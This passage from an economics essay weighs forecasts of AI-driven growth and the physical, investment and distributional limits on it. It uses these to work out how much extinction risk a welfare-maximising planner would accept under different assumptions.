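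Costs and output would not have changed while the agents' success rate rose from 2.5 to 10 percent, a fourfold improvement. Once the rate was high enough for the savings to exceed the cost of checking the agents' work, each further improvement would save money for any client who noticed. But clients take time to notice, and freelance projects are a small part of the economy.

Other work is further behind because it is harder to check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how models did on METR's tasks that need judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

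Tests overstate the models' abilities even within software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those based on OpenAI's and Google's own records of internal research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those based on Google's.

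A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, real work would trail the tests by only a year and a half. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October, so the delay is getting longer. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether that will continue.

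Firms also have to learn how to use the tools. Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10 percent of companies have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Most haven't really started, and some are getting less done because staff spend their time experimenting. If his half-point gain came entirely from that tenth, those companies' productivity rose by about 5 percent. If every company made the same gain with today's models, the economy's productivity would rise by 5 percent, or half a point a year over ten years.

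The clearest evidence that the gap was closing would be TFP, adjusted for how hard people and machines are working, growing by 1.5 percent or more for two or three years. TFP grew at roughly that pace during the computer boom, and a burst of construction couldn't produce such growth. Faster productivity growth in manufacturing, health care or building would also be evidence, since most of the present gains are in software. Naam's ratio would have to shrink too. Employment would respond more slowly. 凤凰网 reports that Goldman Sachs's chief US economist, David Mericle, doesn't expect AI's larger effects on jobs before 2028.

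### What economists and AI experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast US GDP growth in 2030 and 2050, first with all things considered and then under each of three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. The scenarios separate people's views about what AI will be able to do from their views about how it will affect the economy. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

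In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that laws, habits and practical difficulties could delay its use.

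All things considered, the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050, and AI experts expect 3.7 and 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

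The blogger Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters, gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. That growth would make the economy about 260 times as large.

The table converts these forecasts into cutoffs using three assumptions that each favor AI: all growth above the 1.7 percent long-run baseline comes from AI, this extra growth adds to the benchmark's 2 percent, and it lasts forever.

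| Forecast | GDP growth | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of every group, all things considered | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Economists, rapid progress, 2050 | 3.5% | 11% | 2.3% |
| AI experts, rapid progress, 2050 | 5.3% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Bayesian Investor, 2030 to 2050 | 32% | 68% | 6.4% |

A median hides outliers like Bayesian Investor, and whether that matters depends on γ. Suppose 37 superforecasters predict 2.5 percent growth, one predicts 32 percent, and the planner gives each an equal chance of being right. With log utility (γ = 1), the one high forecast raises the planner's cutoff from 5.4 to 10 percent. At γ = 2, it raises the cutoff only from 1.3 to 1.4 percent. A planner with log utility cares about average growth, which a single extreme forecast can change a lot, so a modeller who uses log utility needs the full range of forecasts.

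Economists expect growth of only 3.5 percent a year in 2050 even if AI beats people at most tasks, a rate America managed after the Second World War. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines that did every task would bring growth of 18 percent a year. The economists cite slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the record of earlier technologies. AI that beats people at most tasks would also leave some tasks where it doesn't, and those weak links would limit growth. Still, growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 would mean that firms and governments were failing to use most of AI's ability twenty years after it overtook people at most work. That is a strong claim about institutions, and the history of electricity only partly supports it. Electricity transformed factories in about fifty years, but unlike AI it could not help to redesign them.

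Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. METR's charts alone therefore can't settle the argument.

The survey is also already dated. The average economist gave about a 39 percent chance that AI in 2030 would be no better than the slow scenario. METR's horizon of up to 27 hours is more than three working days, so on METR's tasks at least, models have passed the slow scenario's mark for software more than three years early. The scenarios also cover robots and creative work, and they require AI to match people on cost and reliability, which is doubtful given Naam's figures. Still, people who answered in January 2026 would probably give less weight to slow progress now.

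### Disagreement about dates

Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, who wrote the review of explosive growth with Besiroglu, was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert by improving itself before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

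Surveys of AI researchers give later dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median in the latest large survey is 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. A survey one year earlier gave medians of 2060 and 2164. Because the median for full automation moved 48 years in one year, it is weak evidence of when automation will arrive, and the shift suggests that few respondents had thought hard about the question.

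Suppose the extinction risk came today. For the benchmark planner with γ = 2, the cutoff would be 3.7 percent if growth jumped to 30 percent in 2040, but only 0.2 percent if the jump came in 2116.

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether American GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within one year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, so someone betting on the rise would break even if its probability were 20 percent. The same article quotes a forecast by Gad Levanon of 3 to 4 percent growth through 2031 if there is no recession.

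### What long-term interest rates imply

Market prices reflect the forecasts of investors, who lose money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. The argument applies whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

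Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less then. Someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save at all. Either way, lenders hold out for a higher rate, and borrowers want to spend now. In the standard model the real rate is

$$r = \rho + h + \gamma g$$

where ρ is how much people discount the future, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. With the benchmark's 2 percent discount rate and no extinction risk, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 4 percent under log utility, and growth of 10 percent gives 12 percent. At γ = 2 the rates are 6 and 22 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries and found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

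Actual rates are far below 12 percent. American mortgage rates are close to 7 percent, and the banks whose forecasts Bloomberg collected expect core inflation of 2.4 to 2.7 percent at the end of 2027, so a home buyer pays about 4.5 percent in real terms. Mortgage rates are usually 1.5 to 2.5 points higher than government bond rates, which leaves a safe real rate of perhaps 2 to 3 percent. Long-term government bonds paid about that much or more in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone was thinking about transformative AI.

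Low interest rates are weaker evidence against a growth boom than they seem, because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. Suppose growth either stays at 2 percent or jumps to 30 percent in 2040. By 2056, when a 30-year bond issued in 2026 matures, people in the fast future would be about 90 times as rich as in the slow one, so the payment would be worth almost nothing to them. An investor with log utility would therefore value the bond almost entirely for its payment in the slow future.

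| Chance that growth jumps to 30% in 2040 | Rise in the 30-year real rate, γ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.4 points |
| 100% | 15 points |

So a safe real rate of 2 to 3 percent is good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth by 2040 as nearly certain. It is poor evidence against a one-in-five chance, because that would raise the rate by less than a point, and rates often move that much for other reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds of explosive growth once such AI exists. Combined with Erdil's median date, this implies about a 25 percent chance by 2040, which would raise the rate by only about one point.

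The formula is also unreliable for predicting the level of interest rates. Even without AI, it gives a rate of at least 4 percent, which is more than safe bonds have usually paid. Economists call this mismatch the risk-free rate puzzle. Rates move for many reasons besides expected growth. The banks expect the Fed to raise its rate two or three more times in the next four months to bring inflation down, and borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up whether or not the data centres ever pay off.

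Other forces could hold interest rates down even if investors believed in fast growth. People who expect AI to take their jobs, or to benefit only the owners of capital, have a reason to save more. Few investors plan thirty years ahead, and a trader who bets that rates will rise may wait a decade for the profit. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone confident of fast growth can borrow cheaply now and spend the money, and that rates would rise if many people did so. That is right in principle, but banks lend against income and houses, and they won't lend someone money because that person expects thirty years of fast growth.

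Even with a perfect reading of the real interest rate, the planner could not infer how much growth investors expect from the rate alone, because its formula adds expected growth and extinction risk together. Under log utility, a one-point rise in long-term real rates could mean that investors expect one more point of growth every year, for which the benchmark planner would accept a 6.7 percent risk of extinction. It could equally mean that they see a 1 percent chance of extinction each year.

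## How long could very fast growth last?

In the benchmark, fast growth never ends. At 30 percent a year, output doubles every 2.6 years and grows a thousandfold in about 26 years, an increase that would take about 350 years at 2 percent. Growth that fast must reach some limit within a lifetime, and the planner's tolerance for risk may depend on how soon that happens.

### When would energy use match all the sunlight?

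The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 173,000 TW, which is 8,650 times as much. If energy use grew in step with output at 30 percent a year, it would match all of that sunlight after

$$t = \frac{\ln(173{,}000/20)}{\ln 1.3} = \frac{9.07}{0.262} \approx 35 \text{ years}$$

The exact ceiling matters little, because one ten times higher would add only nine years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use the same kind of formula, which gives about 60 years at 15 percent growth, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand. They assume that AI comes to dominate the world's energy use, though it accounted for only 1.5 percent of electricity in 2024.

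The practical ceiling is much lower, because we couldn't capture all the sunlight. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy excluded the light that Earth reflects, counted only solar panels on land and assumed that they convert 20 percent of the light into electricity. That leaves about 7,000 TW, which energy use growing 30 percent a year would reach in 22 years.

Three developments could push the 35-year date back.

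| Change | What it assumes | Years until energy use hits the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Energy use grows as fast as output | 35 |
| Everything uses half the energy | Industry gets close to the physical minimum | 37 |
| Energy per unit of output falls 1.4% a year | The trend of the past 60 years continues | 37 |
| Output needs a tenth of the energy | People mostly buy things that take little energy to make | 43 |
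| Energy use grows 15% a year, half as fast as output | Energy per unit of output falls 12% every year | 65 |
| Energy comes from the whole output of the Sun | Collectors surround the Sun, and most production moves to space | 117 |

Halving the energy used per unit of output allows only one more doubling of output from the same energy supply, and heavy industry has little room to improve beyond that. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from a series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts the energy use of the best iron and aluminium plants at no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum. That ratio has barely changed in decades.

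A shift towards output that uses less energy could in principle go further. World energy use grew 2.1 percent a year from 1964 to 2024, while output grew roughly 3.5 percent, so energy per unit of output fell about 1.4 percent a year. Energy per unit of output would have to fall 23 percent a year to hold energy use constant during 30 percent growth. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy accepts that efficiency and low-energy services are real sources of growth but argues that they have limits too.

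*This Can't Go On* argues that growth can't continue forever, but commenters on the essay are less sure that value has a physical ceiling. One suggests that a digital mind with a million times the computing power might have far more than a million times the wellbeing. If so, value could keep rising after energy use stopped growing. But the benchmark counts only what people consume, so it would leave out the wellbeing of digital minds.

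Space offers the largest gain but needs the most construction. Energy beamed down from orbit would heat the planet, so the factories and computers that use it would mostly have to be in space too. After the Sun, the next sources are other stars. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest one, and at 30 percent growth the economy would triple in that time. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, sustaining that growth rate would require the frontier to move faster than light once it was about 11 light-years away.

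### Chips, power grids and robots

Other limits could slow growth long before sunlight runs short. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. With 2017 production methods, the economy doubles roughly every year if all output is reinvested, and every 20 months if people consume half of it. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar doubling time, according to Binder's technical post, *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*.

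Growth of 30 percent is therefore slower than Binder thinks the machines would allow. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach Murphy's 7,000 TW in eight and a half years, and after 13 years it would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Binder doesn't expect chips to be the bottleneck because they make up a small part of the equipment needed. At a central estimate of the brain's computing power, one server replaces more than a hundred workers and pays for itself in about a week. A commenter replied that chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times, so extra spending may not speed it up enough. Binder conceded that he hadn't studied the question in detail. The commenter's doubt is reasonable, because input-output tables record what a chip factory buys but not how hard it is to build a hundred more factories at once.

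Power grids would slow growth at the start. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. It grows 19 percent a year at first and then 41 percent, averaging 26 percent over the six years. Output could therefore grow 30 percent a year in the first four years only if electricity use per dollar of output fell.

Solar panels also have to produce the energy used to make more panels. With today's technology, a solar-powered economy's power industry would take 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself, and the economy could grow at most about 60 percent a year. Binder estimates that a stripped-down solar system, with panels designed to last one year instead of 25, could take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. That system needs solar cells that no company yet makes at scale.

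A narrower shortage limits robot production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint accurately, caps humanoid production at about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, but at that pace it would take 330 years to build as many robots as there are American workers. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise over the next few years as suppliers respond.

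### Minerals, land and waste heat

Oil is the first raw material to run short. According to Binder, building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the oil, and at 30 percent growth the economy would reach that size in about five years. Coal could replace oil but would do terrible damage to the climate. Solar power, batteries and nuclear plants could also replace it, but Binder's doubling time would then lengthen to nearly two years, which is still shorter than at 30 percent growth.

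Copper is the next problem. Growing the economy tenfold, which would take about nine years, would require raising the total copper ever mined from about 800 million tonnes to more than 5,000 million. The ore mined would fall from around 0.5 percent copper today to about 0.15 percent. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms are part of ordinary rock, and separating them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires and motors are bulkier.

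Binder's fast solar power system would also run short of materials. At 100 TW, five times the world's present energy use, it would need more iodine and caesium than today's known reserves contain. Tin would run short at around 1,000 TW. Reserves include only what is worth mining at current prices, and seawater contains plenty of iodine. Caesium has no comparable extra source, so the panels would need a different design.

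Land would become a limit later. Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up areas grew as fast as output, they would fill the rest in 16 years. That is too early, because factories can be built upwards, but stacked solar panels would shade each other. Generating Murphy's 7,000 TW would take panels on all land, leaving none for crops or forests.

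Waste heat limits every energy source that adds heat to the planet, including fusion, which otherwise looks almost endless. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth must radiate into space. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so Earth, which absorbs 121,000 TW of sunlight, would warm by 2 degrees Celsius if people added about 3,400 TW. Energy use would pass that level after about 20 years of 30 percent growth, and the warming would come sooner if melting ice and extra water vapour amplified it. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the light anyway. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, argue that heat and energy would cap the size of the economy even if carbon emissions fell to zero.

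Nachtrieb and Smith set the limit at the boiling point of water. DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) quotes their estimate that 15 percent growth would reach it in 67 years, and points out that people would be unable to live on Earth long before then. At 30 percent the same formula gives 38 years. That is two and a half years too late, because their equations start from −18 degrees, the temperature of an Earth without greenhouse gases, rather than the actual average of about 15 degrees. Murphy calculated that energy growth at historical rates would boil the surface in a little over 400 years, but UC San Diego's *Outer Limits* reports that he did not mean this as a prediction.

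The table shows when an economy would reach each limit if its use of the resource grew as fast as output.

| Limit | Size of economy, compared with today | Years at 30% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most oil used up | 4 times | 5 | 15 |
| Copper ore close to ordinary rock | 10 times | 9 | 24 |
| Built-up areas fill habitable land | 67 times | 16 | 44 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 2 degrees | 170 times | 20 | 54 |
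| Solar panels cover all land | 350 times | 22 | 61 |
| Energy use matches all sunlight | 8,650 times | 35 | 95 |

### Time and demand

Some limits have no fixed date because they depend on how quickly people and machines can respond. Binder's example of fast construction is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build. Most factories take one or two years. Firms buy materials throughout the build, so the average delay between buying a machine or beam and opening the factory is only about half the construction time. That delay is small when output doubles every 2.6 years, but large when it doubles every year.

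In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and that a rapid expansion of industry would probably follow. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance fastest, and fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics, to lag. Slow experiments could end fast growth sooner, because at 30 percent growth engineers would have about nine years to find a way around the copper shortage and about twenty to move power generation off the land.

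In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Rinehart (2024) doubts that anything could change that quickly. He quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who points out that ten years of 20 percent growth would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, enough to go from covered wagons to rockets. Clancy doubts that economic models are reliable so far outside experience. Binder replies to this kind of objection that his calculation needs no new inventions, only more copies of machines that already exist. That is a good answer for the first few doublings, but after a tenfold expansion the economy would need new methods to keep growing.

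Demand could run out too. One reader of Binder's post asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is at least nine years of 30 percent growth. Erdil and Besiroglu considered whether people will always want other people to do some tasks, just as they still watch human chess players although computers play better. They think this might be true of 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. With their preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.7, output could still rise to between 3,000 and 36,000 times its current level, which would take 31 to 40 years at 30 percent growth.

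Other commenters answered the question about cars by pointing to arms races, which have no natural end. An arms race would keep factories producing, but it would not raise anyone's consumption.

### Do fixed inputs stop growth or only slow it?

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop growth, and ask whether it would do so before growth became explosive. They first estimate the odds from history. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the invention of farming, and they count one new bottleneck over that period, slower population growth. A simple rule for estimating rare events then gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold.

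They then lower that estimate because land and energy leave room for at least a hundredfold expansion. They write that growth could be explosive even without efficiency gains if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold expansion over 20 years is 26 percent growth a year, just short of their 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

Their energy figures are inconsistent. In one place they put sunlight at 44,000 TW and energy use at 40 TW, which leaves room for a thousandfold increase. Elsewhere they write that people use 0.01 percent of the sunlight, which leaves room for a ten-thousandfold increase. The second figure is closer to the truth, so the first weakens their own case. Both figures concern how much energy exists, but the growth rate also depends on how fast people can build the equipment to capture it.

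*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, raises the more basic objection that constant growth in a fully automated economy is a knife-edge condition, because any input in fixed supply eventually makes growth fade. This is correct as an objection to growth that lasts forever.

But the fading can be very slow. Suppose the stock of machines initially grows 30 percent a year after 5 percent depreciation, savings stay a constant share of output and technology doesn't improve. If fixed inputs such as land earn 5 percent of income, growth takes 53 years to halve. If they earn 20 percent, it takes 13 years. These figures assume that this share stays constant. If nothing could replace the fixed inputs, their share would rise and growth would fade sooner. So the objection does not rule out a decade of explosive growth, but it makes fifty years of it unlikely.

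### What duration does to acceptable risk

Suppose growth in the benchmark is 10 percent for *D* years and then returns to 2 percent, with people keeping what they have gained. The first year of faster growth is again worth 4 units of welfare under log utility and 2 units at γ = 2. Each later year is worth less than the one before, and how quickly the value falls depends on γ.

Under log utility, it shrinks only because of discounting, at 2 percent a year. At γ = 2 it shrinks at 12 percent a year, 2 points from discounting and 10 from the fact that people are getting richer by 10 percent a year and need the extra consumption less. Adding up *D* years gives the total gain:

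$$\text{Gain}_{\gamma=1} = \frac{4}{0.02}\left(1 - e^{-0.02D}\right) \qquad \text{Gain}_{\gamma=2} = \frac{2}{0.12}\left(1 - e^{-0.12D}\right)$$

The cutoff is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and welfare without AI. Welfare without AI is 350 for log utility and 325 for γ = 2. The table includes the same calculation for 30 percent growth.

| Years of fast growth | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 30% growth, γ = 1 | 30% growth, γ = 2 |
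|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% | 16% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 3.5% | 27% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 15.9% | 4.5% | 40% | 6.3% |
| 30 | 20.5% | 4.8% | 47% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 26.5% | 4.9% | 56% | 6.3% |
| No end | 36% | 4.9% | 67% | 6.3% |

With 10 percent growth, half of the total gain for a planner with log utility comes from years of fast growth more than 35 years from now. For a planner with γ = 2, half comes from the first six years and 97 percent from the first thirty. By then people consume 20 times as much as today and have 99 percent of the wellbeing that consumption could ever provide.

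Physical limits therefore hardly affect the cutoff for the planner with γ = 2. If 30 percent growth ended when solar panels covered the land, after 22 years, the cutoff would still be 6.3 percent. Only a shortage within the first few years, such as a lack of power plants or copper, would lower it noticeably. Under log utility, the same 22-year limit reduces the cutoff from 67 to 42 percent. Any figure a log planner derives from endless 30 percent growth depends on output that Earth could not produce.

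### A surge that ends in decline

All these cutoffs assume that growth returns to 2 percent and that people keep their gains. A surge that uses up resources could end worse. Binder's fast solar power system, for example, relies on panels that last a year. If caesium or tin ran short and recycling couldn't recover enough, most of the power supply could be gone within a year or two.

The table compares four ways ten years of 10 percent growth could end. "None" means the planner would refuse AI even if it carried no risk of extinction.

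| What happens after year ten | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to 2% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| Growth stops for good | none | 1.3% |
| Consumption falls back to its path without AI by year 20, then grows 2% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Consumption drops at once to half its path without AI, then grows 2% | none | none |

If growth stops for good, consumption stays at 2.7 times today's level, and the economy without AI catches up in year 50. A planner with log utility cares enough about the years after that to reject the surge. At γ = 2, the early gains to people who are still fairly poor outweigh the later losses to people who are already rich.

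Ecological economists think very fast growth would probably end badly. O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment because economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use. They expect a rebound effect, in which people respond to more efficient factories by producing and consuming more. They also note that humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which mark the safe range for systems such as the climate. Binder replies that solar and nuclear power could sustain very fast growth without fossil fuels. That deals with carbon emissions but not with the land and mining that an economy doubling every two years would soon need in large amounts.

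O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use. In the benchmark, a cap that cut growth from 10 percent back to 2 percent after 20 years would lower the cutoff from 4.9 to 4.5 percent at γ = 2, and from 36 to 16 percent under log utility. Post-growth economists believe that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, a view closer to γ = 2 than to log utility. For a planner who shares that view, even a small chance that the cap prevents a collapse would be worth the lost growth.

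## How much of the extra output would people consume?

Forecasts of AI's effect, from Acemoglu's fraction of a percent to 30 percent a year, are forecasts of output. Wellbeing in the benchmark depends on consumption, which Jones assumes grows 10 percent a year, without deriving that rate from output growth. Growiec and Prettner do model the link between output and consumption in their production equations. But in their welfare calculation, consumption starts at today's level and grows at the full AI rate from the first day, so nobody consumes less to fund investment in machines.

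### Paying for the machines

An economy growing 30 percent a year has to save about half its output, even if each unit of capital produces 0.7 units of output a year and only 5 percent of it wears out. Americans now save about 20 percent, so their consumption would fall from 80 percent of output to 50. If 20 percent of the capital wore out each year, which is still slower than the rate for AI chips that last three years, the economy would have to save 71 percent. People would then consume 29 percent of output, a little over a third of today's share.

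The table shows how this changes the benchmark. In each row, consumption starts at a fraction of today's level and then grows at the full rate.

| Starting consumption, share of today's | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 30% growth, γ = 1 | 30% growth, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 4.9% | 67% | 6.3% |
| 75% | 35% | 4.1% | 66% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 32% | 2.5% | 66% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 27% | none | 64% | 3.7% |

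"None" again means that the planner would refuse AI even if it were perfectly safe.

If consumption halves and then grows 10 percent a year, people need almost nine years to reach the consumption they would have had without AI. They are poorest in those years, so a planner with γ = 2 gives the loss much more weight than one with log utility. Growth has to exceed 6 percent for the halving to be worthwhile at γ = 2, but only 3.4 percent under log utility. At 30 percent growth, people catch up so quickly that even the γ = 2 planner loses little from the halving.

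The timing of the saving matters as well as the amount. Suppose consumption stays on the old 2 percent growth path for ten years while all the extra output goes into machines, then grows 10 percent a year. The cutoff under log utility is 32 percent, the same as with halved consumption, but at γ = 2 it is 3.3 percent instead of 2.5 percent. This path requires some extra output to invest, so it suits an economy whose growth is already speeding up better than one where the speedup has yet to begin.

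In Epoch AI's *GATE*, the planner maximises the discounted value of consumption, not output, so the model accounts for the consumption given up to invest. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. Allowing for uncertain returns and for benefits that investors can't capture lowers the share to about 15 percent. Actual spending is much lower. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper that estimates AI investment at $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027.

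Whether the larger sum would be worth spending depends on γ. People consume roughly three-quarters of world output, so taking 24 percentage points of output out of consumption would cut it by about a third. In the benchmark, a year of that cut lowers welfare by 0.4 units under log utility and 0.5 at γ = 2. Bringing 10 percent growth forward by a year adds 4 units under log utility but only 0.7 at γ = 2. The spending therefore raises welfare under log utility if it speeds up AI by five weeks, but at γ = 2 it must speed up AI by more than eight months. Potlogea and Ho say they can't determine why real investors spend so much less than the model recommends, and they call its growth forecast of 23 percent for 2027 extremely unlikely.

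The paper that Windfall Trust describes avoids the sacrifice by assuming that AI firms can raise money abroad at a fixed rate of return. One country can do that, but a planner acting for all of humanity has no foreigners to borrow from.

Replacing worn-out machines can also use up the gain. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) compares an economy's long-run state with no automation and at an automation level of 0.25. With automation, replacement investment rises from 11 to 22 percent of output because more automated capital wears out faster. Output falls 12 percent and consumption 26 percent. Productivity rises less than 5 percent in this example, so the technology is mediocre rather than transformative, but machines would also wear out in an economy full of chips.

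Saving might rise without anyone deciding to save more. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), people spend most of their wages and little of their income from capital, so when automation moves income from wages to capital, more of it goes into new machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies when this process can fund itself. Early on, automation depends partly on workers' savings, and cutting wages too fast reduces them. Past a point the paper calls breakaway, machine owners' savings are enough. The shift in income can be so strong that automation continues even when the latest step lowers output.

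That would be an odd boom, because it would assure investment but not consumption. It isn't inevitable, though. Trammell and Korinek note that in some models, retirees own most of the capital and are eager to spend it.

### Who would receive the income?

If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to whoever owned them. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) make the weaker claim that automation in general raises the incomes of capital owners and skilled workers. Ownership is very concentrated. Trammell writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, and a cheap house gains little value from automation.

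Trammell thinks that income inequality after full automation could settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person gets everything. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to bring modern machines to workers who have too few.

Everyone else's consumption depends on wages. Average pay is output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. Under full automation, output per worker grows explosively while labour's share falls towards zero, so average pay could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers' skills differ even slightly from those of existing workers, the existing workers' total pay rises, and with enough robots it rises fast. If the skills are identical, wages stagnate. Wages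 do worse if production also requires land or another resource in fixed supply, and with identical skills they then fall towards zero.

Better robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the tools that workers use. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rise during the transition and then fall to a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise robust, because partial automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but they say the later fall depends on how the transition unfolds.

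Labour's share of income need not fall to zero. The summary of Jones and Tonetti's lecture from Princeton (2026) lists three outcomes. Labour's share goes to zero if machines do everything, but capital's share goes to zero if some tasks always need people. In the baseline, the tasks done by people dwindle but never disappear, and capital receives about a third of income. Growth is slower in the last two cases, so a modeller who assumes both explosive growth and widely shared wages needs to explain why the two would go together.

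The problem may not show up in wage statistics either. In Edhan and Hellman's model, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need a person, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

Suppose a tenth of people enjoy 10 percent growth and the rest stay on the old 2 percent path. The benchmark planner, who gives every person equal weight, would then accept an extinction risk of about 5 percent under log utility and 0.5 percent at γ = 2. If AI also made the other nine-tenths worse off, the planner might refuse even a safe AI. At γ = 2, this would happen if they permanently consumed 7 percent less than without AI. Under log utility, the loss would have to reach 36 percent.

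That case slightly understates the owners' gains, because total consumption then grows much more slowly than 10 percent. The third row of the table below keeps average consumption growing at 10 percent and gives all the extra consumption to the same tenth. The last row adds a 20 percent tax on all consumption, paid out equally to everyone.

| Who gets the growth | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
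| Everyone | 36% | 4.9% |
| A tenth of people, at 10% a year each | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| A tenth of people, who take all the extra consumption | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| The same, with a 20% consumption tax shared equally | 31% | 3.6% |

Making the owners much richer hardly helps, but a moderate tax recovers most of what the planner would gain from perfect sharing. On the first day, the payment funded by the tax only returns what the average person paid. After twenty years, it is larger than everything else consumed by someone outside the tenth of people who are owners.

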